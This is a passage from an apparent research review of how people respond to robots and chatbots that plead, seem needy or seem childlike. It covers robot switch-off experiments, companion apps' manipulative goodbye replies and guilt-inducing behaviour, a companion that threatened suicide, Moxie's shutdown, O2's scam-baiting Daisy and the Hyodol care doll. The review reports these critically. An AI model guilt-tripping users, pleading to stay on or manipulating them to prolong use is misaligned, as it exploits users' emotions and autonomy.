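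All 20 participants in Bartneck and Hu's experiment went up to the maximum of 450 volts, though they showed compassion for the robot. In the version of Milgram's experiment that Bartneck and Hu copied, 40% of participants went that far. The two experiments took place decades apart in different countries, so comparing them doesn't measure exactly how much less people care about a robot, but the result is hard to reconcile with the strict media equation.

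In a second experiment, Bartneck and Hu asked 25 students to "kill" a small crawling robot with a hammer, on the pretext that it wasn't intelligent enough to pass on its genes. They all did it, although one protested that the robot was innocent. Students gave robots that were bad at following a light about three times as many blows as those that were good at it. They may have cared less about the clumsy robots, but a reluctant person might also give many light taps where someone else would strike once.

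In *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, Riddoch and Cross (2021) had 65 people aged 18 to 83 spend ten minutes with the more expensive robot Pepper. They then gave each person a mallet and safety goggles and told them to hit Pepper hard on the head once. All but three agreed, but the researchers stopped them before any blow landed because of Pepper's price.

In interviews afterwards, 37 people who had agreed to hit Pepper said they hadn't wanted to but thought it was an essential part of the experiment. One said they would have refused if a friend had asked them to hit a robot at home. Thirty-one were relieved to learn that they didn't have to hit Pepper.

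People judge such acts more harshly when they are only watching. In *The morality of abusing a robot*, Bartneck and Keijsers (2020) showed participants 16 videos of violence and abuse and found no significant difference in how moral participants considered the abuse of a robot and the abuse of a human. Someone could sincerely condemn hitting a robot and still hit one with a mallet when a researcher asks.

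### Authority, choice and the plea

Put side by side, the experiments suggest that the instruction and the plea pull people in opposite directions:

| Experiment | What the experimenter said | Plea | Who held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartneck and colleagues | Switch it off, with no further pressure | Yes | 0 of 38 |
| Horstmann and colleagues | You can switch it off if you would like to | Yes | 13 of 43 |
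| Horstmann and colleagues | You can switch it off if you would like to | No | 1 of 42 |
| Őrsi and colleagues | Switch it off after the task | Yes | 35 of 106, including those who asked for guidance |
| Bartneck and Hu, shocks | Keep increasing the shocks, with repeated urging | Yes | 0 of 20 |
| Bartneck and Hu, hammer | Kill the robot, with repeated urging | No | 0 of 25 |
| Riddoch and Cross | Hit the robot, with reassurance that it was part of the experiment | No | 3 of 65 |

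When people are told to switch off a robot, they have a reason to do it and can feel that the researcher is responsible. Giving them a choice removes that excuse but gives them no reason to spare the robot, and almost everyone in Horstmann's experiment switched it off when it didn't plead to stay on. A plea gives them a reason, which seems to be enough for a minority of people when nobody is pressing them to switch the robot off, but not when an experimenter stands beside them and insists.

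Two results don't fit this account neatly. Bartneck's participants were alone and under no further pressure, but all of them switched iCat off, even though they believed this would erase it permanently. A third of Őrsi's students held back despite a clear instruction.

One possible reason is that Őrsi's students had somebody to ask, whereas Bartneck's had to switch the robot off or disobey. The wording of the plea could also matter. The iCat line that Bartneck and colleagues quote sounds indignant, while Nao said in both experiments that it was afraid, and that fear moved most of the people who left it on in Horstmann's experiment. The experiments differ in too many other ways to tell whether either explanation is right.

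Even in Horstmann's experiment, the choice did not seem entirely free to participants. Asked whether the announcement had seemed like a request (1) or a free choice (5), they gave an average answer of 2.9. Some of those who switched Nao off probably thought that the researchers wanted them to. A robot's plea might work better at home, where there is no researcher to satisfy, but the owner may hear it every night and could soon find it annoying.

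### What hesitation measures

Researchers often treat a long pause before acting as a sign that people feel for the robot or think of it as alive. Riddoch and Cross tested this by asking people what they had been thinking. Thirty said they had needed time to take in the instruction, 25 had worried about the cost of the robot, 18 had been thinking about the mallet, which was surprisingly heavy, and seven had been working out how to do the most damage.

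Some people hesitated because they felt for Pepper, but response times alone can't identify them. A quick response doesn't show indifference either, since 44 people got up without protest and many of them later said they hadn't wanted to. The long pauses after Nao's unexpected outburst in Horstmann's experiment could likewise reflect confusion, as that team suggests.

The times are also hard to compare between experiments. Bartneck and colleagues timed participants from the experimenter's instruction until they had fully turned the dial, so their figures include the robot's begging. Horstmann and colleagues started timing after the plea and stopped at the first push of the button. Whether people left the robot on is a better measure of protectiveness, preferably with an open question about why.

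### Whether a childlike robot is harder to switch off

None of these experiments varied a robot's apparent age. The researchers changed the robot's intelligence, manners, status, movement or plea, but kept its face, body and voice the same. The responses to Nao's pleas don't show that people are reluctant to switch off a childlike robot, even though Nao is small and said it was afraid of the dark and looked forward to birthday presents. Everyone in Horstmann's experiment met the same small robot, and nearly everyone who heard no plea switched it off, so a childlike body was not enough to stop them.

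The birthday talk didn't obviously make people more likely to leave Nao on either. It came up only in the sociable conversations, which had no reliable effect on that choice. This is weak evidence about age, because those conversations also included jokes and, in one of them, a complaint from the robot that it had already watched every show.

Riddoch and Cross provide the best hint that age might matter. Five of their 65 participants compared hitting Pepper to hitting a child. They mentioned its small size and childlike voice, and one recalled an introductory video that gave its age as four. Others compared Pepper to a puppy, a pet or an animal. All of these people felt that Pepper was weak and couldn't fight back, but an adult character could also give that impression, and nearly all participants agreed to hit Pepper anyway.

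The pleading Nao belongs in the childlike and needy cell of the two-by-two table of age and need at the start of this report, and none of these experiments compared it with a needy adult. An experiment to separate the two cues would need four versions of one system, in which a childlike or an adult character either pleads or says nothing. Both characters should plead in the same words. "Please leave me on" would be better than "I'm afraid of the dark", which makes any speaker sound young.

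The body should also stay the same, because Faber's work with tall and short tables suggests that size affects how people respond to a robot. The researchers could vary the voice and stated age, then ask participants how old the character seemed. Participants should be able to choose whether to switch the robot off, but should lose something, such as part of their payment, if they leave it on. Otherwise they might do so out of curiosity or politeness.

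Such an experiment would have to be much larger than Horstmann's. Suppose that 30% of people leave the system on after an adult's plea and 45% after a child's, while about 2% leave either silent version on. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the plea works better for the child, at the usual 5% significance threshold, researchers would need about 170 people in each of the four groups, or nearly 700 in all.

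### From robots to chatbots and voice assistants

Finding 700 people would be easier online, with a chatbot or voice assistant instead of the robot, and this would also remove the problem of body size. But the test would be somewhat different, because closing a chat window doesn't seem to end anything. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), for example, people only said goodbye to a companion chatbot. Deleting a character along with its memory of the user would be closer to what Bartneck's participants thought they were doing to iCat.

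Pleas might also be less effective from an AI without a body. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Loughnan and colleagues, 2025), 975 people rated 26 entities and judged ChatGPT about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock. If a plea works only on people who believe the system can suffer, it should fail with most users of such a chatbot.

That belief may not be necessary, though. Some of Li's participants comforted a chatbot while saying it couldn't really feel anything, and some of Riddoch and Cross's felt upset about hitting Pepper even though they knew it was a machine. ChatGPT is also a general assistant that doesn't normally present itself as a frightened character. People might rate a companion differently if it had a name, a child's voice and months of shared conversations with them, particularly just after it had asked them not to delete it.

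## What companion apps and other deployed characters show

Experimenters have scripted laboratory robots to beg to stay on. Companion apps, which companies sell as friends, partners or characters to talk to, sometimes make similar pleas to paying customers. People may talk to these apps for months, so researchers can use them to study how users respond to a needy character they know well.

### Replies to a goodbye

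Many people say goodbye to a chatbot instead of closing it. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp found farewells in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, one of the earliest generative chatbots, and in about 12% of those with Flourish, a wellness app. The share passed 50% in very long conversations. A farewell signals that the user is about to leave and gives the app a chance to respond.

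The team collected 200 replies to farewells from each of six popular apps. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o played the user, chatting for four exchanges and then sending a prewritten goodbye. Two people judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative. They classed 59% of replies from PolyBuzz as manipulative, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai, 13.5% from Chai and none from Flourish.

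The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps. It falls to 31% when Flourish is included. The abstract calls the goodbyes "real farewells", although a language model played the user.

The most common tactic, in 34% of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Another 21% presented the chatbot as hurt or dependent, for example by saying it existed only for the user. De Freitas and colleagues call this "emotional neglect", and it is the clearest vulnerability cue of the six tactics. It appeared in about 79 of the 1,000 replies from the five apps. The other tactics, again as shares of the manipulative replies, were pressing the user to answer a question (20%), hinting at something the user would miss (16%), describing holding the user back (13%) and ignoring the goodbye (3%). Some replies used more than one tactic.

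"Manipulative" covers a wide range of messages here. A friend might say "You're leaving already?" just to be polite, but telling someone after four exchanges that you exist only for them is harder to excuse.

It is unclear how much of this the companies intended. The team picked popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, and users write many of the characters on such apps. A jealous vampire character, for example, may be clingy because whoever wrote it wanted that. Flourish shows that a companion can let people leave, but we can't tell from one wellness app which design choice made the difference.

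Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, found similar replies when they tested five companion apps by hand in November 2025. When they told each character that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app, most expressed sadness or asked them to justify the decision. Nomi's character wrote, "Wait, please don't go! I value our friendship and would miss you deeply". Because they sent only one such message per app, the test shows that a new user can easily run into such a plea, but not how often this happens.

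### Whether the replies prolong use

De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 participants talked for 15 minutes to a chatbot called Jessie. The researchers then told them to say goodbye, and Jessie answered with either a polite goodbye or one of five manipulative replies from the audit. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

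In another experiment, 1,137 different people read a short exchange ending in one of the same manipulative replies or a neutral one. They rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table combines the two experiments:

| Chatbot's reply | Average time stayed after the reply | Messages sent | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite or neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
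| Has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving early | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people longer than the polite goodbye. The needy reply ("I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!") had the smallest effect, adding about 26 seconds, and it raised the intention to quit by 24 points. People who read it were also more inclined to criticise the app to others and to think the company deserved to be sued. A cliffhanger kept people longest and did not measurably increase their intention to quit, so it would work better for a company that wanted longer sessions.

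According to the abstract, manipulative farewells increased engagement "by up to 14×". The multiple is so large mainly because people who got a polite goodbye sent almost nothing afterwards. That goodbye closed the conversation, whereas the other replies invited an answer. A friendly question such as "Are you doing anything nice tonight?" might also have kept people talking, and without that comparison it is hard to say how much of the effect came from manipulation. Participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so some may have been happy to stay.

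### Curiosity, anger, guilt and politeness

People might stay because they feel guilty, want to know what comes next, or are annoyed and want to say so. After the chat, participants rated how much guilt, curiosity, anger and enjoyment they had felt when they read Jessie's reply. De Freitas and colleagues used a mediation model to estimate how much of the extra engagement each feeling explained.

Curiosity explained part of the effect of "one more thing" on how long people stayed and how many messages and words they wrote. The needy reply made people less curious than the polite goodbye did, which worked against staying. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages and words after every manipulative reply, but not why they stayed longer. Angry people seem to have written a quick retort and left. One told Jessie, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

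Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects. The result for guilt is a little surprising, because several of the replies seem written to make people feel guilty. But De Freitas and colleagues had doubted that guilt would matter, since people mostly feel guilty towards those they are close to, and the participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes.

In a follow-up experiment with 1,160 people, the cliffhanger worked equally well after five minutes and after fifteen. The experiment didn't test the needy reply, and fifteen minutes is too short to form a close relationship, so guilt might still keep people with a companion they have known for months.

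Politeness may matter more than the questionnaire suggests, because it had no questions about politeness. The team read 250 conversations in which people wrote back after a manipulative reply. People were polite in 43% of them and repeated that they were leaving in 75%. After the needy reply, 54% were polite, 21% pushed back and 2% seemed curious. One person answered a string of emotional pleas with "You have been more than enough". The politeness looks like mild protectiveness, similar to the comfort Li's participants gave a chatbot that blamed itself. It could also be habit, since people are used to softening a goodbye.

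### Users who feel needed

Long-term users describe the guilt that the experiment didn't find. *Too human and not human enough* (Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues, 2022) analysed 582 posts about mental health, written between 2017 and 2021, from a Reddit forum for Replika users. Replika told users it was lonely and missed them when they were away. One user felt guilty for not talking to their Replika enough and imagined her sitting by her phone. Another said theirs "began to cry" when told they planned to delete it. That user deleted it anyway, then asked the forum how to deal with the guilt.

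Laestadius and colleagues call this "role-taking", meaning that users considered what the chatbot seemed to need when deciding what to do. They argue that this distinguishes dependence on Replika from dependence on something like social media, which users don't see as having needs. Some users liked being needed, and one said that they and their Replika helped each other get through the day. Others called it "clingy" or "toxic" but stayed.

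Knowing that Replika was a program didn't reliably prevent these feelings. One user wrote both that "she's not real" and that they really loved each other. But many users were unsure what Replika was, partly because it described itself as "real" and "alive". They may have felt guilty because they thought it might suffer. If so, a plainer answer about what it was could have helped.

In one post, a user felt "extreme guilt" for "raising" a depressed Replika by being negative around it, and couldn't delete it because it was their best friend. This sounds like a caregiver's guilt, but the user apparently thought of the character as a friend, not a child. Evidently, a system can make someone feel responsible for how it turned out without looking or sounding young.

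Newer work finds the same behaviour in other apps. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people, nearly all aged 18 to 25, who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. Thirteen of them also shared parts of their chats. One woman's companion repeatedly asked whether she really loved him and didn't accept her answer when she said yes. A man told his companion that he was tired of studying, and it replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He immediately turned from his own tiredness to ask what was worrying it.

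In the most extreme case, a companion threatened suicide when a woman tried to break up with it. The threat frightened her, and she said she was afraid to try another AI relationship. This character, too, was created by another user, who based it on a mentally ill character in a book. Chen and Hiniker say that companions "are designed to hold onto users tightly", but interviews and chats can't show what the designers intended. The companion may have been faithfully imitating the character in the book.

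Such scenes can also cost users money. One woman's companion blocked her whenever they argued, and she used up her free messages trying to win him back, then had to pay for more. An autistic man thought his $40 was well spent because his companion said it was autistic too and that its family had also failed to accept it. The companion's invented hardship seems to have made him feel understood, as the self-disclosures did in Lee's experiment. Rauh and colleagues found that Replika also tied affection to spending by displaying the companion behind its subscription screens and having it express pleasure when the user bought it something.

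Users' sense of obligation to a chatbot can also affect their relationships with other people. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which examines accounts relevant to teenagers' use of companion chatbots, reports that some users felt guilty about leaving the chatbot or pursuing relationships offline, and that an offline relationship could seem like a betrayal. If this happens often, a needy companion could do more harm by discouraging a user from going on a date than by briefly delaying a goodbye.

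### Less trust, more attention

Claims of closeness can also put people off. In *COMPANIONSIM*, Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026) had a language model write 2,240 conversations between a user and a chatbot. Most of the chatbots showed one of 13 companion-like behaviours, such as validating the user, describing emotions or claiming a relationship. The chatbots were rated first by 628 people in the United States, then by 3,646 people in the United States, Britain, India and Nigeria.

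Companion-like behaviour slightly lowered ratings of how likeable the chatbots were and how far people would rely on them. Claiming a relationship with the user ("my darling") lowered likeability, humanlikeness and both emotional and practical trust in both samples. Inventing relationships with other people ("My sister and I were talking the other day") lowered both kinds of trust in both samples. In the American sample, women and older people reacted negatively to companion-like behaviour, while men and younger people showed no clear effect.

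This is good evidence that a more intimate chatbot isn't automatically more trusted. It is weaker evidence about companion apps, because the raters read invented conversations instead of having their own. In one example, the chatbot says "my darling" while answering a question about critical thinking, which would make most people uncomfortable, but someone who has spent six months with a romantic companion may expect it. Anthis and colleagues also didn't include begging or claiming to need the user among the 13 behaviours, so their results are only indirect evidence about vulnerability.

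A needy plea can hold attention even if it lowers trust, because people don't have to trust a chatbot to answer it. Curiosity about the "one more thing" can be enough to keep someone talking, and someone who finds the chatbot creepy may stay to tell it so. The Replika users who called their companion toxic kept talking to it because they felt guilty or feared being lonely. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), 22 adults talked to a chatbot called Day over a month, and some felt "pushed" when it kept probing the same subject. Users may find it easier to answer such a chatbot than to refuse.

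A company can also gain from a tactic that most of its customers dislike. Suppose 100 people each use an app for ten minutes a day, or 1,000 minutes in total. If a needier character drives away 20 of them but leads five others to stay an extra hour a day, the company's preferred measure, total use, rises to 1,100 minutes, even though average trust could fall sharply. Whether this happens in practice is unknown, because De Freitas and colleagues measured staying and wanting to quit in different people, none of whom had a long relationship with the chatbot.

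### When a character is shut down or changed

A character can seem vulnerable without a scripted plea when its maker is about to shut it down. In December 2024, Embodied announced that it was closing and that its children's robot, Moxie, would probably stop working within days. Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) reports that Moxie cost $799, was meant for children aged five to ten and depended on a remote AI system that Embodied could no longer pay for. The company offered no refunds.

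Moxie is the deployed character here that best fits the baby schema. It stood 15 inches tall, and Aftermath's *AI Company That Made Robots For Children Went Bust* describes a small blue robot with a big expressive face, made with autistic children in mind. Parents posted videos of children crying as they said goodbye. Embodied gave parents a letter to help explain the closure. AppleInsider's *The death of a robot designed for autistic children* says the letter came from the "Global Robotics Lab".

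Adults were upset too. Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’* describes an owner named Heather asking Moxie whether she should keep it on her shelf once the company turned it off. Moxie said yes, so that they could "keep chatting and have fun together", though the shutdown would make that impossible. Some parents offered to pay subscription fees far higher than Embodied had considered, and according to its chief executive, others suggested buying the company.

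These offers are among the strongest signs of protectiveness towards any deployed character, because they involved money, or at least the promise of it. But the parents may have wanted to protect their children from a loss more than to protect Moxie. The videos also can't show how most children reacted, because a video of a child who isn't upset is unlikely to go viral.

Adults have reacted in similar ways to changes in Replika, which presents itself as a friend or partner. When its maker began charging for some previously free features in late 2020, Laestadius and colleagues found users mourning lost friends and accusing the developers of "lobotomizing" their Replikas. Some who couldn't afford the subscription mentioned self-harm or suicide. Users also worried for their Replikas, and described both themselves and the characters as victims of the company. *The quasi-domestication of social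 chatbots* examines posts about a series of updates in 2023 that changed how Replika responded. De Freitas and colleagues mention grief-like reactions after Replika lost its erotic role-play feature.

GPT-4o is a useful comparison because OpenAI offered it as a general assistant, with no childlike body and no stated age. When OpenAI replaced it in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users objected that the company restored it for paying subscribers within days. Some said they had lost a friend. OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT again in February 2026, despite further protests. Some users objected for practical reasons, such as preferring its writing style, so attachment doesn't explain all of the protests.

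People can therefore grieve for a system that doesn't seem young. Moxie's face and size may have made its loss harder, but regular conversation and the feeling of being known could explain much of the grief in all three cases. Separating these causes would require comparing Moxie's owners with owners of an equally talkative robot that looked like an adult, and no such robot shut down at the same time.

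### A grandmother for scammers

Elderly personas are rare among deployed systems, and the best-known one was built to waste scammers' time. In November 2024 the British phone company O2 introduced Daisy, an AI with the voice of a chatty grandmother, to take calls from fraudsters. TechRadar's *Daisy the AI grandma is here to answer calls from scammers* says that O2 got Daisy's number onto the "mugs lists" that scammers use to find victims. Daisy told callers long stories about her family and failed to follow their instructions, such as typing in a web address.

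Virgin Media O2, the parent company, says that Daisy kept numerous fraudsters on the line for 40 minutes at a time. OPB's *A phone company developed an AI 'granny' to beat scammers* (2024) describes a recording in which one of them shouts that it has been nearly an hour. The company selected these successes and gives neither an average call length nor a count of the calls that ended quickly. Willison (2025), in *O2 unveils Daisy, the AI granny wasting scammers’ time*, found it hard to tell whether Daisy was a lasting project or a marketing gimmick.

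Daisy's age probably helped in the same way as Eugene Goostman's. Many people expect an old woman to struggle with a computer, so a caller may blame a strange answer on her age rather than suspect a machine. But the scammers stayed on the phone because they thought she was about to give them money, not out of deference or protectiveness. Apparent frailty attracts people who want to exploit it as well as people who want to help, and measuring only call length wouldn't distinguish between them.

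O2 also used Daisy to advise its customers. In Virgin Media O2's *O2's AI granny Daisy unveils what she's learnt*, she appears as "Head of Scammer Relations", an old woman familiar with scammers' tricks, and tells customers to hang up on suspicious callers and ring back on an official number. The company evidently expected old age to suggest confusion to scammers and good sense to customers, but it gives no figures on whether anyone was more likely to follow the advice because it came from Daisy.

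### Whether apparent age mattered

None of this evidence can show how much a character's apparent age affects its users. Every participant in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues talked to the same character, Jessie. Their audit recorded what characters said but did not compare older characters with younger ones. Rauh and colleagues note that users can often set a companion's age, but they used default settings as far as possible.

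In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal and Zhou (2026) analysed 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities and sorted companions into ten roles, including soulmate, philosopher and coach. They linked soulmates to emotional support, but also to manipulation, distress and strong attachment. Even with this many posts, the link doesn't show whether soulmates encourage attachment or attract people already prone to it. Agarwal and Zhou also inferred signs of addiction from the posts, so a user who writes dramatically could look more addicted than one who writes with restraint.

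Forums also attract people with something to report. Laestadius and colleagues searched for posts containing words such as "depressed" and "lonely", and found 218 describing bad or potentially harmful experiences and 144 describing good ones. That ratio is weak evidence about Replika's millions of users, most of whom never posted. Chen and Hiniker recruited some participants because they had already written publicly about their relationships, and let participants choose which chats to share. These methods can show that users sometimes feel obliged to look after a chatbot, but not how many do.

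A company's own records would include the quiet users but would have a similar flaw. If people with childlike companions said longer goodbyes, that might be because gentle or lonely people choose childlike companions. Researchers also can't tell from logs whether a user stayed longer out of guilt, curiosity or enjoyment.

These cases show that a character doesn't have to seem young to make people feel responsible for it. Chen and Hiniker's participants were dating their companions, and the Replika users mostly wrote about theirs as friends and partners. These companions were needy adults, a combination that the laboratory experiments on switching off robots didn't test. There is no matching group of users with needy childlike companions, so we can't tell whether youth would have made the guilt worse.

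A companion app company could fairly easily test whether a companion's apparent age changes how users respond when it says it will miss them. It could randomly assign new users a companion that seems either 10 or 40 years old, and have half the companions in each group say at every goodbye that they will miss the user. After three months, the company could compare how long people stayed after saying goodbye, how much they spent, and how many had deleted the companion. It should also ask users whether they had felt guilty, because guilt may keep people using the app and so make the other results look good.

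## Field trials of robots designed to be cared for

Some designers make robots dependent on people because they think looking after a robot is good for whoever does it, whereas a companion app that says it is lonely may benefit the company more than the user. Caring for a doll might give an old person a routine and a role, teaching a robot might make a child think the lesson through, and passers-by might leave a park cleaner by assisting a robotic bin that needs help. Field trials give some idea of whether these benefits are real.

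### A doll that waits at home

Hyodol is a soft doll in the form of a seven-year-old child. Local governments in South Korea give or lend it to old people who live alone. *7살 손주 ‘효돌이’로 돌봄 주고받는 쌍방향 소통* (구, 2026) reports that 185 local governments are involved, and *In aging South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* (Arab News, 2026) reports that about 14,500 dolls are in use. The doll reminds people to eat and take their medicine, plays songs and quizzes, and can hold a conversation using ChatGPT.

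Kim Ji-hee, who runs the company that makes the doll, says the character was designed to depend on its user because many older Koreans have spent their lives providing for their families and feel empty once nobody needs them. When the user comes home, the doll says, "Grandma, where have you been? I waited for you all day". It also asks, unprompted, for a pat on the head, a hand to hold or a bite of the user's snack, which it can't eat.

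The Hyodol doll ties some of its requests to a healthy habit, though a companion app could use similar requests to keep someone chatting. *Investigating Older Adults' Use of a Socially Assistive Robot* (2024) describes how the doll asks people to hold its hand after they have taken their medicine, which makes taking a pill part of looking after a pretend grandchild. The approach draws on behavioural activation, a treatment for depression that encourages people to monitor and repeat healthy activities.

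Many users accept the role of caregiver. *Socially Assistive Robot Hyodol for Depressive Symptoms of Community-Dwelling Older Adults* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes people knitting clothes for the doll and tucking it in at night.

### Six months with Hyodol

Jung and colleagues also ran one of the largest studies of such a robot, surveying 278 people in rural and medically underserved areas when they received the doll and again about six months later. The participants' average age was 81, and 93% lived alone.

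| Measure | At the start | About six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Depression score (0–15) | 6.69 | 5.05 |
| People at high risk of depression | 92 | 51 |
| Loneliness (20–80) | 44.0 | 41.3 |
| Taking medicine as prescribed (0–20) | 11.2 | 12.2 |

Every outcome improved by a small to moderate amount. The high-risk figures show only the net change, and the reported odds ratio implies that 60 people left that group while 19 joined it.

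Every participant had a doll, so it is hard to say how much of this was due to it. The first surveys ran from December to March and the second from July to November, when people may feel better anyway. Participants also received home care visits, and video sessions in which professionals assessed and counselled them. Jung and colleagues acknowledge these problems and call the findings preliminary. People with unusually bad scores also tend to score closer to average the next time, even without treatment.

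The 14 people whom clinicians diagnosed with significant depressive symptoms did not reliably improve. Their score on a second depression questionnaire rose from 5.1 to 6.9 out of 27, though in such a small group the change could easily be due to chance. A welfare office shouldn't assume the doll can replace treatment.

The study also offers a rough test of whether caring for the doll was what helped. If it was, people who stroked the doll more should have improved more, but the number of strokes, taps and knocks in the doll's logs did not predict improvement. People who started conversations more often did improve more. The 21 most talkative users improved by 4.7 points on the 15-point depression scale, compared with 1.0 point for the 22 least talkative. This result fits companionship better than caregiving, although counting touches is a crude way to measure care, and people who were already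 recovering may have felt more like talking.

Some controlled evidence supports care robots in general. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* (2026) describes a two-month study of 60 older people living alone, half of whom received an AI care robot. Isolation, loneliness and depression improved more in the half with the robot. In interviews, people credited the robot's company and the return of a routine, both of which a robot could provide without seeming to need anything. The review also mentions another Hyodol study in which loneliness and depression fell in some groups of users, but the decreases were not statistically significant.

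### People who gave the doll back

The companion robot Hyodol was less welcome than satisfaction scores suggest, since many people returned it even though it was free. In *Perceptions and experiences of Korean American older adults with companion robots*, Lee, Yun and Park (2024) gave Hyodol to 41 older immigrants in the northeastern United States. Six returned it within a week. After four months, the researchers offered to let the rest keep it, and 24 did while 11 returned it.

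Diagnosed depression was more common among people who kept the doll (nine of 24) than among those who gave it back at the end (none of 11). Lee and colleagues also say that those who kept it spent more time alone, but their table shows the reverse, with 13 hours a day for those who kept it and 19 for those who gave it back. So it isn't clear that the loneliest people want the doll most.

The most common complaint among the 11 was noise, because the doll speaks without warning. Others disliked its recorded messages. One woman had adored it at first, but "it repeats the same words. Then I realize it's a robot." Three had health problems, such as arthritis or blindness, that made it hard to respond when it said "touch me" or "pat me", so requests meant to make them feel useful could instead remind them of what they can no longer do.

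The doll's requests also caused some of the same guilt that Replika users described. People who saw it as a grandchild felt burdened when it asked them to play and they couldn't, and others felt sorry for leaving it alone while they were busy. Kim argued that people suffer when nobody needs them. That may be true of someone who has little to do all day, but the doll gives a busy person another obligation.

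Lee and colleagues' study also provides rare field evidence about deference to a childlike character. Participants called the doll knowledgeable because it gave them health information, and forgave it for getting the weather or the season wrong. Their ratings of its warmth and competence correlated so closely that the researchers combined them into one measure. With only 35 participants, this is weak evidence about how the two judgments relate, but there is no sign that looking like a small child made the doll less credible on health.

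It is less clear whether participants acted on what the robot told them. Lee and colleagues report that participants took their medicine more reliably, but they also say that higher scores on their scale mean worse adherence, and the scores rose, so either the reported improvement or the description of the scale must be wrong.

### Infantilising, deceiving and watching old people

Giving a woman of 80 a talking doll in a gingham dress can look like treating her as a child. The best reply is that she plays the grandmother, an adult role in which somebody depends on her. That reply holds only if she wants the role. Four of the people who returned Hyodol after four months said it would suit others better, and some who returned it suggested housebound people. That could be generosity, or a polite way of saying they weren't people who needed a doll. Letting people refuse the doll without losing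 their home visits would answer much of the objection.

A harder problem is that users may think the doll has needs. Inquirer's *Can AI robots replace family* reports that Korean users of companion robots called them "human" or "family", and that none called them machines or dolls. These words don't show that the users were confused, since people also call their dogs family. But someone with dementia may believe that the doll has been waiting all day, and may cut short an outing to get back to it. The company could keep the doll's greeting but remove the line about waiting.

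Another worry is that the doll will replace human company. Oh Sun-hwa, a nurse quoted by Arab News, says she has seen it significantly ease depression, but fears that relatives will visit less if they think a device is caring for their parents. Semafor reports a similar concern that users will come to prefer such devices to people. Accounts from two of Lee's participants suggest that the doll can also bring people together. One sent her distant family videos of herself playing with it, and a couple who found it hard to talk to each other began taking it to the park and chatting with it on a bench. These are anecdotes, and Jung and colleagues measured loneliness but not how often anyone visited.

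Hyodol also passes information to guardians and welfare centres, including what users report about their mood, pain, sleep and meals. Kim says that users consent to this in advance and that the company uses voice recordings only internally, to train the chatbot. One reason for monitoring is that South Korea recorded more than 3,920 "lonely deaths" in 2024, in which people died alone and nobody found them for some time.

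Some of the monitoring is harder for users to notice. *Detection of depression risk among older adults using home-deployed socially assistive robots* (2026) used records of how people interacted with Hyodol to identify those at risk of depression without a questionnaire. The method caught most of the people at risk but also flagged many who weren't. An unnecessary visit from a social worker does little harm, but people may tell a robot that acts like a grandchild things they would never tell the welfare office, and they can easily forget a consent form they signed months earlier. The Japanese students who confided in a chatbot similarly seemed to forget that researchers would read their answers.

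### Taking the doll away

Someone who has dressed a doll and put it to bed every night can't simply replace it when it breaks, as they would a blood-pressure monitor. The crying children in the Moxie videos show how upsetting the loss can be. Trials can cause the same loss when researchers take the robots back. *Mysterious cohabitation with socially assistive robots among three underserved groups* (Lee, Baek and Park, 2026) reports on 12 people who talked to a ChatGPT version of Hyodol at home for eight months, after which the researchers collected the dolls. The participants were chosen because they used the doll regularly, so they were probably among the people who would miss it most.

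The Korean American study avoided this by letting people keep the doll. A town that lends out hundreds of them could promise the same, or at least keep the basic functions working if the money runs out or the company fails.

The 2026 study also shows that a childlike body doesn't determine how people see a robot. The older participants treated Hyodol as family, middle-aged men treated it as a friend or colleague, and adults with disabilities saw it as an understanding companion.

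### What childlike expressions convey

If some older people don't want a robot grandchild, designers might give a robot just a few childlike features. In *Design and Evaluation of Affinity Expressions for Child-Like Characteristics Robots*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2023) built CareBot, a home-care robot with an abstract body, an animated face and, for most of its expressions, a child's voice. They showed six expressions to 32 volunteers aged 63 to 83 and asked what each one conveyed.

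Most people recognised "enthusiastic" (91%) and "indifferent" (84%), and just over half recognised "safe". Only a quarter recognised "friendly", slightly more than the one in six expected from guessing, though Huang and colleagues report that every expression beat chance. The designers had intended the "safe" expression to reassure people, but accidentally produced a vulnerability cue. One volunteer thought that its open mouth and wide eyes made the robot look frightened and in need of protection.

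Huang and colleagues conclude that big eyes, cute movements and children's voices make a robot more approachable. The comments partly support this, and one volunteer called the child's voice very friendly. But CareBot had no adult version for comparison, and the questionnaire asked what people liked in children, not what they liked in a robot that helps around the house. The study didn't measure whether anyone's health or mood improved.

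### A baby seal and its rivals

Paro, a robotic baby seal, is a better-tested alternative to a robotic child. It is soft and white, weighs 2.7 kg, and has big black eyes and long lashes. It moves its head and flippers, squeals, and responds to touch and sound. Care homes use it mostly with people who have dementia. Paro has many baby schema features, but it asks for much less than Hyodol does because it can't speak.

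Paro also has what the Hyodol studies lack, namely comparisons with other things that residents might enjoy. Two reviews, *Ageing society and the challenge for social robotics* and *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia* (2021), describe several:

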